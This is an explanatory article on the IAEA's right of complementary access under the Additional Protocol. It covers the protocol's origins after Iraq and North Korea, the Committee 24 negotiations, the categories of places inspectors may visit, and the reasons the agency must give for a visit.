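# Complementary access: the rights and procedure of IAEA visits under the Additional Protocol

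## What complementary access is and why it was created

Complementary access is the right of inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to visit places in a country that ordinary nuclear inspections do not reach. The right comes from the Additional Protocol, an agreement that a state adds to its safeguards treaty with the IAEA. The model text for these protocols, INFCIRC/540 (Corrected), dates from 1997. The IAEA uses complementary access mainly to check that a state has no nuclear material or nuclear work beyond what it has reported.

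The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna. It had 181 member states in December 2025 and has about 2,500 staff, according to ABC17 News. Its Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states that meets about five times a year, sets policy and makes the final decisions on most safeguards matters. The secretariat, the permanent staff led since 2019 by Director General Rafael Grossi, sends out the inspectors. They carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). That figure does not list complementary access separately.

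The IAEA describes safeguards as its means of verifying that states use nuclear material and technology only for peaceful purposes. Nuclear material is essentially uranium, thorium and plutonium. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement covering all such material in its peaceful activities. These agreements are called comprehensive because of that coverage, and they all follow one model, INFCIRC/153, which the Board approved in 1971. Each state reports its nuclear material and the facilities that handle it, and inspectors check the reports. Article 2 of the protocol adds a much wider declaration, which also covers such things as nuclear fuel cycle research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture and export of specialised equipment.

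### What inspectors could do before 1997

The opening paragraphs of the comprehensive agreement give the IAEA the right and the duty to see that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, reported or not. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a three-volume history written for the US Department of Energy, distinguish between the correctness of a state's reports, meaning that everything in them is accounted for, and their completeness, meaning that nothing is missing from them. The procedures later in the agreement gave the IAEA good tools for checking correctness but poor ones for checking completeness.

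During routine inspections, inspectors could go only to "strategic points", places inside a declared facility that the IAEA and the state had agreed in advance were enough for tracking the nuclear material there. They could not go into the building next door, even on the same fenced site, or visit the rest of the country.

Gaps in what states had to report made this worse. Uranium ore concentrate fell below the purity at which the full procedures began. Small quantities of nuclear material could be exempt. A laboratory could build and spin-test centrifuge rotors, which are used to enrich uranium, without telling the IAEA, because the rotors did not yet contain uranium. Until the Board changed the rule in 1992, a state had no firm duty to report a new plant earlier than 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and by that point construction might be almost finished.

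The IAEA did have one way past these limits, the special inspection. Paragraph 73 of the model agreement allows one, with access to further information or locations, when the IAEA considers that what it normally gets is "not adequate for it to fulfill its responsibilities". If the Board finds the matter essential and urgent, it can require the state to accept the inspection without delay, and it can report a refusal to the UN Security Council. But governments and officials came to see special inspections as confrontational, to be used only when the director general already had a compelling case. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the right and added that it expected such inspections "only on rare occasions". Rosenthal and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether the Board meant that violations would be rare or that the IAEA should hold back even when it suspected one.

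North Korea tested the procedure a year later. Its safeguards agreement had entered into force in April 1992, and it told the IAEA that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single campaign. Swipe samples from the plant indicated several campaigns. The United States then supplied satellite images of two undeclared structures nearby that looked like disguised waste stores. Samples from them could have helped determine how much plutonium the country had made, but North Korea called them military facilities and refused entry. Hans Blix, then director general, formally asked for a special inspection. The only earlier one had been in Romania, where a new government requested it to clear up its predecessor's activities. North Korea refused, and the Board demanded an inspection within three months. North Korea rejected that demand too and threatened to leave the NPT. The Board found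 it in breach and went to the Security Council, which did not get the inspectors in either.

The IAEA detected the discrepancy, pursued it and reported it, all under the old agreement. It had some luck, because the suspect structures stood close to declared facilities where inspectors were already taking samples. But the special inspection gave the agency no way to ask to see a building without first accusing its owner.

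### From Iraq to the model protocol

Iraq had already shown that a state could hide nuclear work close to facilities under inspection. After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA used exceptional powers from the Security Council to uncover a large nuclear weapon programme there, even though Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory at the Al Tuwaitha research centre, but had secretly separated plutonium and run uranium enrichment equipment elsewhere on the same site. It had larger plants at undeclared sites around the country. At least one government had suspected one of them, Al Tarmiya, before the war. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have done much with that suspicion if it had heard of it earlier, because it would have needed far stronger evidence to call for a special inspection.

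The second volume of the *Review of the Negotiation* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) uses the Board's records to trace the debate over whether closing the gap required a new treaty. In 1995 the secretariat set out two readings of the existing agreements. On the generous reading, a duty to verify that nothing is undeclared implies whatever powers the duty requires, while on the strict reading each power must be explicit. Spain leaned towards the generous reading and thought that an interpretative declaration might be enough. Egypt wanted the strict one. The secretariat urged caution because each safeguards agreement is a bilateral contract, which the IAEA cannot reinterpret alone. States could grant extra access voluntarily, but they could also withdraw it, and the secretariat wanted something more stable.

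So the extra rights went into a separate legal instrument. The secretariat submitted a draft protocol in May 1996, and in June the Board set up a committee, open to all member states, to negotiate the text. It was called Committee 24 because it was the twenty-fourth committee the Board had created. It met from July 1996 to April 1997, and the Board approved its model protocol without change on 15 May 1997. That was fast for such a far-reaching agreement, in large part because of the five years of studies, field trials and consultations beforehand.

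### Why "access" and not "inspection"

Under the safeguards agreement, inspections are part of an accounting system and are meant to verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA has to reach a technical conclusion, usually once a year, for each area in which a facility accounts for its nuclear material. The protocol does not change that system. None of its articles applies to inspections, which Rosenthal and colleagues give as one of many reasons why the word "inspection" does not appear in it.

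The choice of word matters in practice. During a routine inspection of a reactor, an inspector may still visit only the strategic points. To enter another building on the site, even on the same day, the inspector needs complementary access, which has its own grounds and notice rules. States also had reason to keep the two separate. Under the protocol, inspectors would visit workshops and laboratories that had never been under nuclear regulation. Many governments already thought that the secretariat did its accounting checks too mechanically, and they did not want the same routine spread across private industry.

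Article 1 of the Additional Protocol sets out how its rights fit together with the separate rights in the safeguards agreement. The agreement's provisions apply to the protocol where they are relevant and compatible, and the protocol prevails where the two conflict. The negotiators could therefore leave out clauses on subjects the agreement already covered, such as the settlement of disputes.

Committee 24 did not agree on those two sentences until its last meetings. In October 1996 the chairman proposed sorting the provisions of the safeguards agreement into four lists: those that would apply to the protocol, those that would apply with additions, those the protocol would replace, and those with no bearing on it. The model agreement has 116 paragraphs, and the committee dropped the idea at the urging of the United States.

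Delegations argued at greater length over whether to call the protocol "an integral part" of the safeguards agreement. Germany and Belgium wanted the phrase because they feared that without it the protocol would need its own clauses on amendment and duration. Germany also argued that without it the protocol's easier visa rules for inspectors might cover only visits under the protocol. France, the United Kingdom and several other European states preferred "additional and supplementary". The secretariat's lawyers thought both wordings had the same legal effect. The American delegation thought the real worry was that the wording might shift responsibilities between national governments and Euratom, the European nuclear authority, which is a party to the safeguards agreements of EU states. The chairman cut the disputed sentence, the committee recorded its understandings separately, and the Board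 endorsed them.

A state without a safeguards agreement cannot conclude an Additional Protocol, because the protocol is not a standalone treaty. Once in force, the protocol lasts only as long as the agreement, so the right of complementary access ends when the agreement does.

### Which states have accepted it

The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025. Of these, 144 also had additional protocols in force, including 138 with comprehensive safeguards agreements. Guinea and Somalia brought protocols into force in 2026, according to a statement to the Board by the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS. That makes 146 states with protocols, if nothing else has changed.

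No rule requires a state to conclude an additional protocol. No delegation proposed such an obligation for states with comprehensive agreements, and the committee never debated one. Some phrases in the foreword to the model text might look like a call on these states to accept a protocol, but Rosenthal and colleagues judge any implication of a duty "at most ambiguous". If a state with a comprehensive agreement does conclude a protocol, the protocol must contain every measure in the model.

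A sizeable minority of states, 47 at the end of 2024, had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force but no Additional Protocol, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Signing a protocol does not bring it into force. Algeria signed in 2018, but the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*, a status list for the end of 2024, lists no date of entry into force for it.

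Diplomats are now arguing about Saudi Arabia. It recently took on a comprehensive agreement but has not signed the protocol, as Murphy (2026) reported in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*. A planned nuclear cooperation deal with the United States, which American lawmakers have yet to approve, would not require it to sign. Grossi still called the deal's inspection terms "very satisfactory". They would permit inspections at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared nuclear sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Short notice is useful at those sites but does nothing about undeclared plants, which were the reason for writing the protocol.

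The six states that have protocols without comprehensive agreements are the five nuclear-weapon states of the NPT (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) and India. Their protocols "vary significantly" from the model (NTI, 2021). Each nuclear-weapon state decides which measures to accept, and their offers to the Board in May 1997 differed widely. The United States promised to accept the whole text, except where information or locations had direct national security significance. France and the United Kingdom offered measures, including complementary access, for activities that involved states without nuclear weapons. Russia and China made similar offers but left out complementary access.

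### The parts of the right

Where the right applies in full, inspectors may ask to see any place on the site of a nuclear facility, other locations that the state has declared and, under tighter conditions, places anywhere else in the country. The IAEA needs a reason, and a more specific one where the state has reported no nuclear material. It must give notice, normally a day but in some cases two hours or less. Inspectors may carry out only the activities that the protocol allows for that kind of place, from looking around to taking environmental samples. The state may ask for arrangements that protect commercial secrets, safety and information useful to bomb-makers, provided the IAEA can still give credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity at the location. If a state refuses a visit altogether, the dispute goes to the Board.

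## Where inspectors may go, inside and beyond declared sites

Article 5 of the Additional Protocol covers five groups of places. A state must open the first three without exception: nuclear sites, other places where it has declared nuclear material or ore, and decommissioned facilities. The other two are declared locations without nuclear material and any other location the IAEA specifies. If a state cannot give access to a location in these two groups, it must try to satisfy the IAEA in another way.

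| Place | Article 5 | Where the state declares it | Example | If the state is unable to give access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any place on a site | 5.a.(i) | 2.a.(iii) | A workshop beside a research reactor | No exception |
| Other declared locations with nuclear material or ore | 5.a.(ii) | 2.a.(v) to (viii) | A uranium mine | No exception |
| Decommissioned facilities | 5.a.(iii) | No separate item | A dismantled reactor | No exception |
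| Declared locations without nuclear material | 5.b | 2.a.(i), 2.a.(iv), 2.a.(ix)(b), 2.b | A factory making centrifuge rotor tubes | Every reasonable effort through other means |
| Any location specified by the IAEA | 5.c | Nowhere | A warehouse or military base | Every reasonable effort at adjacent locations or through other means |

The numbers in the table follow the corrected model text, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints. Japan's protocol has the same cross-references (Japan Atomic Energy Agency, *Protocol Additional to the Agreement Between the Government of Japan*). Other accounts differ, sometimes by mistake. Hirsch (2004), in *The IAEA Additional Protocol*, puts the manufacture of enrichment equipment under Article 2(b)(iv), which does not exist; the correct reference is 2.a.(iv).

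The numbering can also differ where a nuclear-weapon state accepted only some of the measures, as the United Kingdom did. The UK government's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2005) is the text of a protocol signed in 1998. It does not require the UK to describe the buildings on a site, so uranium mines are item (iv) instead of item (v), and the later items move up too. Its Article 5 is also narrower, giving access to places in designated facilities instead of any place on a site. The UK has had a newer protocol since 31 December 2020.

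### Any place on a site

A site is the area a state marks out around a nuclear facility in the design information it gives the IAEA. It must also include neighbouring installations that provide or use essential services, such as waste stores and hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive objects. Inspectors may ask to see anything on the site, including offices, machine shops and empty sheds.

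Small users of nuclear material also have sites. A university laboratory might be a "location outside facilities", the protocol's term for a place that customarily uses one effective kilogram or less. This accounting unit gives more weight to plutonium and enriched uranium, so one effective kilogram equals one kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium.

A building can be part of a site regardless of who owns it. In its guidance for states, the IAEA expects many sites to contain buildings that belong to different parties, and it wants them all declared because a state could readily use the nearby infrastructure and expertise to convert them to nuclear work. A laboratory that a private company rents at a national research centre is therefore part of the site. Under this rule, as Hirsch points out, Iraq would have had to declare the buildings near its inspected reactor at Al Tuwaitha,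 and the IAEA could have entered them.

The state draws the site boundary, so it could leave out a nearby building it would rather not open. Under IAEA guidance, the site should be a geographically coherent area that includes everything functionally related to the facility, and Article 2.b.(ii) lets the agency ask what goes on at a nearby place that it thinks might be related. But the state's duty to give access to a building outside the boundary is not absolute.

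### Mines, stores and dismantled plants

Article 5.a.(ii) covers places that hold nuclear material or ore to which the full accounting rules do not apply. They include uranium mines, plants that concentrate uranium or thorium, and places that hold large stocks of either element not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment, material that the IAEA has exempted from safeguards, or certain wastes containing plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

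A state must describe each location that holds more than ten tonnes of impure uranium or twenty tonnes of impure thorium. It reports smaller stocks of more than one tonne only as a national total, and only if that total exceeds ten tonnes of uranium or twenty of thorium. A shed with five tonnes of uranium concentrate may therefore never be listed individually. To visit it, the IAEA would apparently have to specify the location itself, under the more qualified right in Article 5.c.

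The third group is decommissioned facilities. A facility is decommissioned once the state has removed or disabled the equipment essential to its use, so that it can no longer handle nuclear material. One example is a research reactor without its core and cooling system. A facility that has stopped operating and sent its nuclear material away, but still has its essential equipment, is "closed-down" and still has a site. Without the clause on decommissioned facilities, a state could take a facility off the list and inspectors would have no unqualified right to return and check that it was still inoperable.

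### Declared locations without nuclear material

Article 5.b covers laboratories, factories and other places that the state has identified under four parts of Article 2:

- **2.a.(i):** nuclear fuel cycle research that uses no nuclear material and that the state funds, authorises, controls or commissions. A government-funded team developing enrichment equipment would qualify. Basic science and research on medical isotopes would not.
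- **2.a.(iv):** the manufacturing and construction work listed in Annex I of the protocol, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes or building hot cells.
- **2.a.(ix)(b):** imports of specialised equipment, where the IAEA has asked the importing state to confirm what another state reported about the export. The agency reworded this item in its corrections to the *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1998), so older copies of the text read differently.
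- **2.b:** private research on enrichment, reprocessing or the processing of certain wastes, and the nearby activities that the IAEA suspects are related to a site.

The remaining items in Article 2 do not need to be on this list. The buildings on a site already have their own group, exported equipment is in another country, and ten-year plans may concern places where nothing has been built yet.

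Hirsch's example for this group is the Kalaye Electric workshop in Iran, which Iran acknowledged in February 2003 was producing centrifuge components. The workshop's activity fits the group, but it would belong here only if Iran had declared it. If the workshop stood on a nuclear site, Article 5.a.(i) would apply and Iran would have no alternative to granting access. If Iran had hidden it in an industrial district, the IAEA would have to specify the location itself. Iran signed a protocol in December 2003 but has never brought it into force.

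Article 5.b covers locations "identified by" the state. This wording fits the last kind of place in 2.b awkwardly, because the IAEA picks out a suspicious place near a site and then asks the state to describe it. If the state does not answer, it has arguably identified nothing, and the IAEA could then turn to Article 5.c.

### Any location specified by the IAEA

The fifth group can include any kind of place. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, a location is usually any geographical point or area that the state has described or the agency has specified. It could be a warehouse, a field, a private house or a military base. *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017) confirms that both the safeguards agreement and the protocol permit access to military facilities. Al Tarmiya, one of the large enrichment plants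 that Iraq never declared, would have been in this group.

Inspectors make such a visit to carry out location-specific environmental sampling, and they must take samples before doing anything else. They also need a question or inconsistency to resolve, as they do for declared locations without nuclear material.

As a result, a declared centrifuge workshop is open to a fuller visit than a concealed one. This is slightly perverse, because the IAEA has its weakest right of entry at the kind of place the protocol was written to find. Concealment still breaches the duty to declare, and a trace of uranium in the samples would damage the state far more than declaring the workshop would have.

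### The dispute over constitutions and private property

The state's duty to give access weakens as the places get further from nuclear material because governments have less control over them. A government can require a reactor operator it licenses to admit inspectors, but it may have no such power over a private machine shop. In most countries, people can also expect more privacy where the state regulates less. Rosenthal and colleagues write that Committee 24 had to avoid both a protocol too weak to improve safeguards much and a large expansion of state control over private business.

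The IAEA secretariat's first draft of the protocol required states to give unconditional access to sites, places with nuclear material and research locations. Elsewhere, states had to provide "the greatest degree of access", taking into account their constitutional obligations "with regard to proprietary rights or searches and seizures". The next drafts extended that condition to research locations.

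In October 1996, Germany argued that individuals' rights, particularly constitutional ones, needed protection under every article of the protocol. Belgium asked that any visit take account of existing constitutional obligations. Spain accepted that international law prevails over domestic law but still found the draft unacceptable, because parts of it conflicted with constitutional rules on private property. With Japan's support, Spain proposed a strict rule for installations under state control and a "best efforts" rule for the rest.

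Australia led the other side, arguing that a state cannot join a treaty and then avoid its duties by citing domestic circumstances. The Netherlands, the United States, France, Turkey, New Zealand and Greece agreed. The secretariat had already made a similar objection to proposals to make the duty to provide information subject to national law. It warned that such a clause would leave each state free to neutralise the protocol through its own legislation.

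Australia's principle is sound law, but it leaves an official without guidance when a factory owner refuses entry and no statute allows anyone to force it. A constitutional exception would have solved that problem, but it would also have made the IAEA's rights different in every country, because each government would have interpreted its own constitutional limits.

The compromise was to leave constitutions unmentioned and address the possibility that a state might sometimes be unable to provide access. The secretariat suggested borrowing from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to provide alternatives. The United Kingdom thought the same phrase could address the constitutional concerns. Brazil and Argentina also saw no need to mention constitutions if a state could use its best efforts.

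Germany tried again in January 1997, this time proposing a constitutional condition on access to every location, including those with nuclear material. Belgium, Chile, Algeria and Saudi Arabia supported it. Seventeen other delegations and the secretariat opposed it. Germany asked the committee to postpone the matter until it had settled the preamble.

The deadlock ended with a change to the preamble. Germany had earlier proposed that it mention "the rights of individuals", but the United States and the United Kingdom had resisted. In January the United States proposed text that included those words, and most delegations accepted it. The chairman then concluded that the committee could drop the constitutional condition from the access article. Egypt wanted a separate paragraph on constitutional obligations and "the demands of sovereignty". Germany and Spain joined the majority in opposing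 it, which suggests that they were more worried about private citizens and firms than about the state's prerogatives.

The chairman's draft required a state that could not give access to take "all possible measures" to satisfy the IAEA by other means. Australia preferred to keep this wording, but Germany proposed "every reasonable effort" instead. The United States, Greece, the Netherlands and Austria accepted Germany's phrase because they thought it carried considerable weight among lawyers. The chairman recorded that the committee recognised the phrase as a serious obligation.

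### Is "every reasonable effort" a loophole?

Under Article 5 a state must provide access, and the duty to make "every reasonable effort" applies only if it is unable to do so. In October 1996 Germany proposed that states "make every reasonable effort to provide access", which would have weakened the main duty, but the committee did not adopt that version.

Under Article 2.b, a state's only duty regarding private research is to make "every reasonable effort" to report it. During the debate on that article, Mexico objected that the words were imprecise and might create loopholes. This criticism has more force for Article 2.b than for access.

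A state that cannot provide access must still try, without delay, to meet the IAEA's requirements by other means. If it cannot open a private factory, it might provide the firm's shipping records or arrange for inspectors to examine the finished parts elsewhere. An offer that did not help answer the agency's question would not be enough if the state could reasonably do more.

Still, the final text is looser than the secretariat's later drafts in two respects. The drafts let a state fall back on other means only if its constitutional obligations prevented access, while the final text lets it do so if it is "unable" to provide access for any reason. The drafts also required the state to achieve a result, by taking "such measures as are necessary otherwise to satisfy Agency requirements", while the final text requires only an effort to satisfy them.

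The protocol sets no test for whether a state is unable to provide access. A government that has never passed a law on entry to private premises could truthfully say that it cannot force an owner to let inspectors in, but it would struggle to defend that position for long. Rosenthal and colleagues find that the committee rejected constitutional and legislative limits on access for every group of places, and the secretariat told delegations that a state joining a treaty undertakes to bring its own law into line. A state can avoid the problem by legislating in advance, as the United States did when it provided for search warrants.

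How much the IAEA loses by accepting a substitute for access depends on the place. Soil or vegetation outside a fence may carry traces from a plant that processes uranium. A workshop that makes centrifuge parts and has never held uranium would leave no such traces, so samples taken nearby could not replace an inspection inside.

A state that abused the phrase "every reasonable effort" could still face further demands, because the protocol leaves the IAEA's older powers in place. Kerr and Nikitin note that the director general can call for a special inspection after a refusal. The right to request one has no such clause. The clause is a serious duty for a state that acts in good faith, but a state can also use it in bad faith to gain time and offer weaker evidence. The IAEA then has to decide whether the matter is worth a confrontation.

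### Places a state offers itself

Under Article 8, a state may itself offer the IAEA access to places that Articles 5 and 9 do not cover, or ask it to carry out verification at a particular location. The IAEA must make every reasonable effort, without delay, to act on such a request.

A government might invite the IAEA to a building to answer a public accusation about it before the agency has asked to visit. This arrangement is flexible because the protocol's rules on reasons, notice and permitted activities are written for visits under Article 5. The two sides would therefore have to settle what inspectors may do. A visit by invitation is weaker evidence than one the IAEA chose, since the state picks the place and time. An invitation does not affect the agency's right to ask for access elsewhere.

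### Sampling across a wide area

Every access right in Article 5 applies to a particular place, while Article 9 covers cases where the IAEA does not know where to look. It would let inspectors take air, water, soil, vegetation or smear samples at a set of locations to judge whether undeclared nuclear work is going on anywhere in a wide area. If a state cannot give access to a chosen location, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA elsewhere.

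Many governments doubted the method. Mexico called the proposal excessive in March 1996 and wanted the method used only if there was full confidence in its effectiveness. China objected that nobody had shown it was feasible and raised questions of security, confidentiality and cost. European states worried that a trace found in one country might have come from another, because their borders are close together and their rivers run through several countries with different levels of nuclear activity.

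Germany proposed separating wide-area sampling from sampling at a named location and requiring the Board to approve wide-area sampling before it could be used. Belgium, Spain and Germany also wanted the text to require technical feasibility and cost-effectiveness. The United States opposed that, and Germany gave way. Belgium then questioned whether a binding agreement should contain a power whose full implications nobody yet knew. The secretariat replied that including it now would avoid having to amend the protocol if the technology improved.

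The Board must approve both the use of the technique and its procedures, and the IAEA must consult the state. Rosenthal and colleagues infer that the state does not have to agree. The committee did not write the procedures. Japan expected them to be very detailed, down to how the IAEA and the state would choose sampling points and agree on a plan.

The Board does not appear to have given its approval. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary still says the agency needs approval before it can seek access, and mentions no decision or procedures. Until the Board acts, the IAEA cannot use the protocol to survey a region for signs of hidden work. It has to find a lead by other means and then name a place.

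If the Board approves methods for wide-area environmental sampling, a 2006 provision of the U.S. Code requires the president to notify Congress of them, assess how well they can detect nuclear activities and state whether the IAEA may use them on American territory. Another provision, *Application of national security exclusion to wide-area environmental sampling*, bars such sampling anywhere in the country unless the president first reports to Congress that it meets set conditions, including that it is necessary.

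## What reason the IAEA must have

The IAEA needs a reason for every visit, and under Article 4.a of the Additional Protocol that reason depends on the kind of place. Inspectors may visit sites and other places with nuclear material to make sure that nothing there is undeclared. They may visit a decommissioned facility to check that the state has decommissioned it. Elsewhere, they generally need a question or inconsistency to resolve.

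| Purpose | Article | Places | What the IAEA needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assure the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities | 4.a.(i) | Any place on a site; other declared locations with nuclear material or ore | No particular doubt, but it must choose places selectively |
| Resolve a question or inconsistency | 4.a.(ii) | Declared locations without nuclear material; any location specified by the IAEA | A question about whether the declaration is correct and complete, or an inconsistency relating to it |
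| Confirm decommissioned status | 4.a.(iii) | Decommissioned facilities and former locations outside facilities | The state's declaration that the place is decommissioned |

Decommissioning is the simplest case. The IAEA does not need to doubt a state's declaration before checking it, but it has access only "to the extent necessary" to confirm that declaration. At a dismantled reactor, that means checking that the essential equipment has been removed or disabled. Inspectors could not use this purpose to investigate a rumour about a company that now rents part of the building.

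### The argument over purpose

The IAEA secretariat's first three drafts of the protocol listed the places inspectors could visit but gave a purpose only for visits to decommissioned facilities and for environmental sampling at undeclared places. In the paper that accompanied the third draft, the secretariat explained that it needed enough access to be sure nobody was hiding nuclear work beside a declared facility to use the same infrastructure. It also wrote that it did not intend to verify the new declarations systematically.

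From December 1995, several states without nuclear weapons proposed a much tighter limit in the text, under which inspectors could come only to resolve questions or inconsistencies. Brazil, Egypt and Japan argued for this, and Argentina, Belgium and Cuba later joined them. Argentina and Belgium wanted to allow access only for questions that concerned a possible undeclared activity involving nuclear material and that consultations had failed to settle. Japan drafted a separate article on the purpose of access, which would have applied the restriction everywhere, including inside nuclear sites.

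These states were worried about private industry, because a broader purpose would let inspectors justify visits to more places.

Australia replied that inspectors also had to check whether a state's declared programme was consistent with its stocks of nuclear material and its capacity to produce more. Greece, Sweden, New Zealand and Denmark backed Australia. Iraq had shown why it would be dangerous to allow access at nuclear sites only when the IAEA had a question. The first volume of the *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* notes that some of Iraq's secret work went on in buildings next to ones under inspection. Under Japan's rule, inspectors could not have looked inside a hidden laboratory that gave no outward sign, because the IAEA would have had no question to ask about it.

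The United States wanted largely unrestricted access at nuclear sites for the same reason. It added that the IAEA needed a way to reach places no state had declared, or it would only be "fighting the last war". The secretariat said it had left out the restriction deliberately. It argued that it had shown no tendency to abuse its rights and that the Board could stop it if it did.

A compromise began to form in October 1996. Nigeria and the United Kingdom rejected limiting access to cases involving questions or inconsistencies but agreed that the article needed an explicit purpose. Germany similarly asked for a ban on systematic or mechanistic verification and for the IAEA to give reasons with each request. The chairman's next draft let inspectors seek assurance that nothing was undeclared at places where the state had declared nuclear material, but required a question or inconsistency for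 access elsewhere. Rosenthal and colleagues think states accepted this partly because nuclear regulators already controlled most of the places with material, while the others were generally in private hands.

The committee was less willing to state the purpose in the preamble. Early drafts of the preamble mentioned assurance of the absence of undeclared material and activities. The United States wanted to strengthen this to "credible assurance", while Belgium wanted to mention only enhancing the IAEA's ability to detect them. The chairman removed the whole passage, which made the protocol easier to apply to states without comprehensive safeguards agreements. The purpose remained in Article 4 and in the article on managed access, where it has more legal force than it would in a preamble.

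Germany also objected that in practice nobody can determine that something is absent. The secretariat answered that it did not claim to do so for a whole country, but that it should be possible at a specific location. This is a fair answer for a building that inspectors can walk through, but the IAEA learns little about other places from a single visit that finds nothing.

Australia and its allies got what they most needed from the negotiation. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site without having to suspect anything, which closes the gap that Iraq used. Japan and its allies kept routine checks out of private workshops, which significantly limits what the IAEA can verify. For example, a declared factory for centrifuge rotor tubes can make equipment for a weapon programme, yet inspectors cannot visit it merely to check that its declaration is accurate. A rule allowing a few such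 visits a year without a stated doubt would have deterred false declarations better, but the committee would not accept sending inspectors to private firms that had given no reason for concern.

### Selective access

Article 4.a opens with a general rule that the IAEA "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" the information in a declaration. Nobody defined the two adverbs, and the record shows that some delegations did not understand the difference between them. Rosenthal and colleagues infer that the IAEA should not run complementary access visits like its accounting inspections, which are meant to reach a statistically sound conclusion for every balance of nuclear material.

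A declaration under the protocol would be hard to verify systematically because, as the secretariat pointed out, most of the information is qualitative, such as a description of what a building is for. On the natural reading of the rule against systematic verification, the IAEA could not set out to visit every declared building once every five years, but it could return to the same building several times if something there remained unexplained.

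The preamble adds that the frequency and intensity of activities must be "kept to the minimum consistent with" stronger and more efficient safeguards, but it sets no number of visits after which a state may refuse. If the secretariat overused its right of access, it would be up to the Board to respond, which it could do by cutting the safeguards budget or giving the director general direct orders.

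Within these limits, the IAEA may visit sites and other places with nuclear material "on a selective basis". In January 1997 Germany proposed adding "such as random sampling". The United States objected that random sampling contradicted selection, and the committee left the phrase out. Random sampling works well for estimating how many of a thousand similar fuel rods are defective. It is less suited to finding a secret laboratory, because there may be only one, and a random draw would ignore what the IAEA may already know about which buildings have the power supply or ventilation to house it. However, random sampling would have protected the secretariat from complaints that it was singling a country out, and a state could not have predicted which building would be chosen.

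The committee did not say who makes the selection, so Rosenthal and colleagues assume that the secretariat does. The negotiators left only a few hints about how it would choose. The secretariat told them it would ask for access if an inspector saw something he or she did not understand. It also expected to combine most visits on sites with routine inspections, to save money. The safeguards agreement requires the IAEA to concentrate those inspections on material that could readily be used in weapons, so sites with plutonium or highly enriched uranium would probably receive more complementary access too.

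Since then the IAEA has developed a more deliberate way of planning, called the state-level concept. The agency considers a country's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole, instead of working through the same checklist for each type of facility. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) explained the method to the Board after member states raised questions about it.

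For every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA has the same general objectives, which are to detect the diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. It then works out the routes by which each state could obtain material for a weapon, and sets technical objectives for detecting activity along them. A country with an enrichment plant has different routes from a country with one small research reactor. An internal document for each state lists the objectives and the measures for meeting them, in the field and at headquarters.

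Suppose one route runs through a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel. A research reactor site with hot cells would then be a sensible choice for complementary access, because workers could use the cells to separate plutonium on a small scale. An office block on the same site would usually rank lower.

Under this method, the IAEA also considers its experience in a state and how well the state cooperates. Such judgements can look political to outsiders, so the IAEA promised uniform procedures and equal treatment for states with the same type of agreement. In 2014 it had tailored approaches for 53 states, all with additional protocols in force, and planned to extend them to others. It told the Board that the method created no new rights or obligations. If an analysis points to a private factory, the IAEA can therefore use it to decide where to look for information, but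 it still needs the question or inconsistency that Article 4.a requires for access there.

### What counts as a question or inconsistency

The committee tried and failed to define "question" and "inconsistency", so the only definition is the wording of Article 4.a.(ii). It requires a question "relating to the correctness and completeness" of the declaration, or an inconsistency relating to the information in it. The secretariat decides whether such a question or inconsistency exists. It should consult the state as far as practical, but the state does not have to agree.

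Completeness matters more than correctness because a secret workshop would not appear in the state's declaration. If the IAEA could ask only about correctness, it would struggle to justify visiting any place the state had left out. Some delegations tried to remove the word "completeness", but the committee kept it. The Board had already decided in March 1995 that safeguards should verify both correctness and completeness.

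Brazil proposed in 1995 that an inconsistency must be "significant". The committee refused, although nobody wanted inspectors to spend time on trivial errors. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, it did not want to let states challenge a request by arguing that the inconsistency was too small. Such an argument would be hard to settle before a visit, because the IAEA may not know until it has looked whether a few kilograms of missing metal are a clerical mistake or the first sign of a secret workshop.

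The article does not restrict what the IAEA may compare a declaration with. Under the state-level concept, the agency evaluates all the safeguards-relevant information it has about a state, which can include the state's own reports, inspection results, satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and information from other governments. The US Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004), a report recommending ratification, treats this comparison as one of the main benefits of the wider declaration. The declaration gives the IAEA a baseline for checking information from elsewhere, including what member states pass on.

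If another government had given the IAEA a tip about Iraq's plant at Al Tarmiya before the Gulf War, the tip alone would have been a weak basis for a special inspection. Under an Additional Protocol, it could have justified a question about whether Iraq's declaration was complete.

Foreign intelligence can be mistaken, or come from a government with an interest in accusing its rival, and Iran objected to requests on such grounds in 2020. The protocol does not require the IAEA to prove a tip before asking about it. As a safeguard, the agency must examine the information and hear the state's response before concluding anything.

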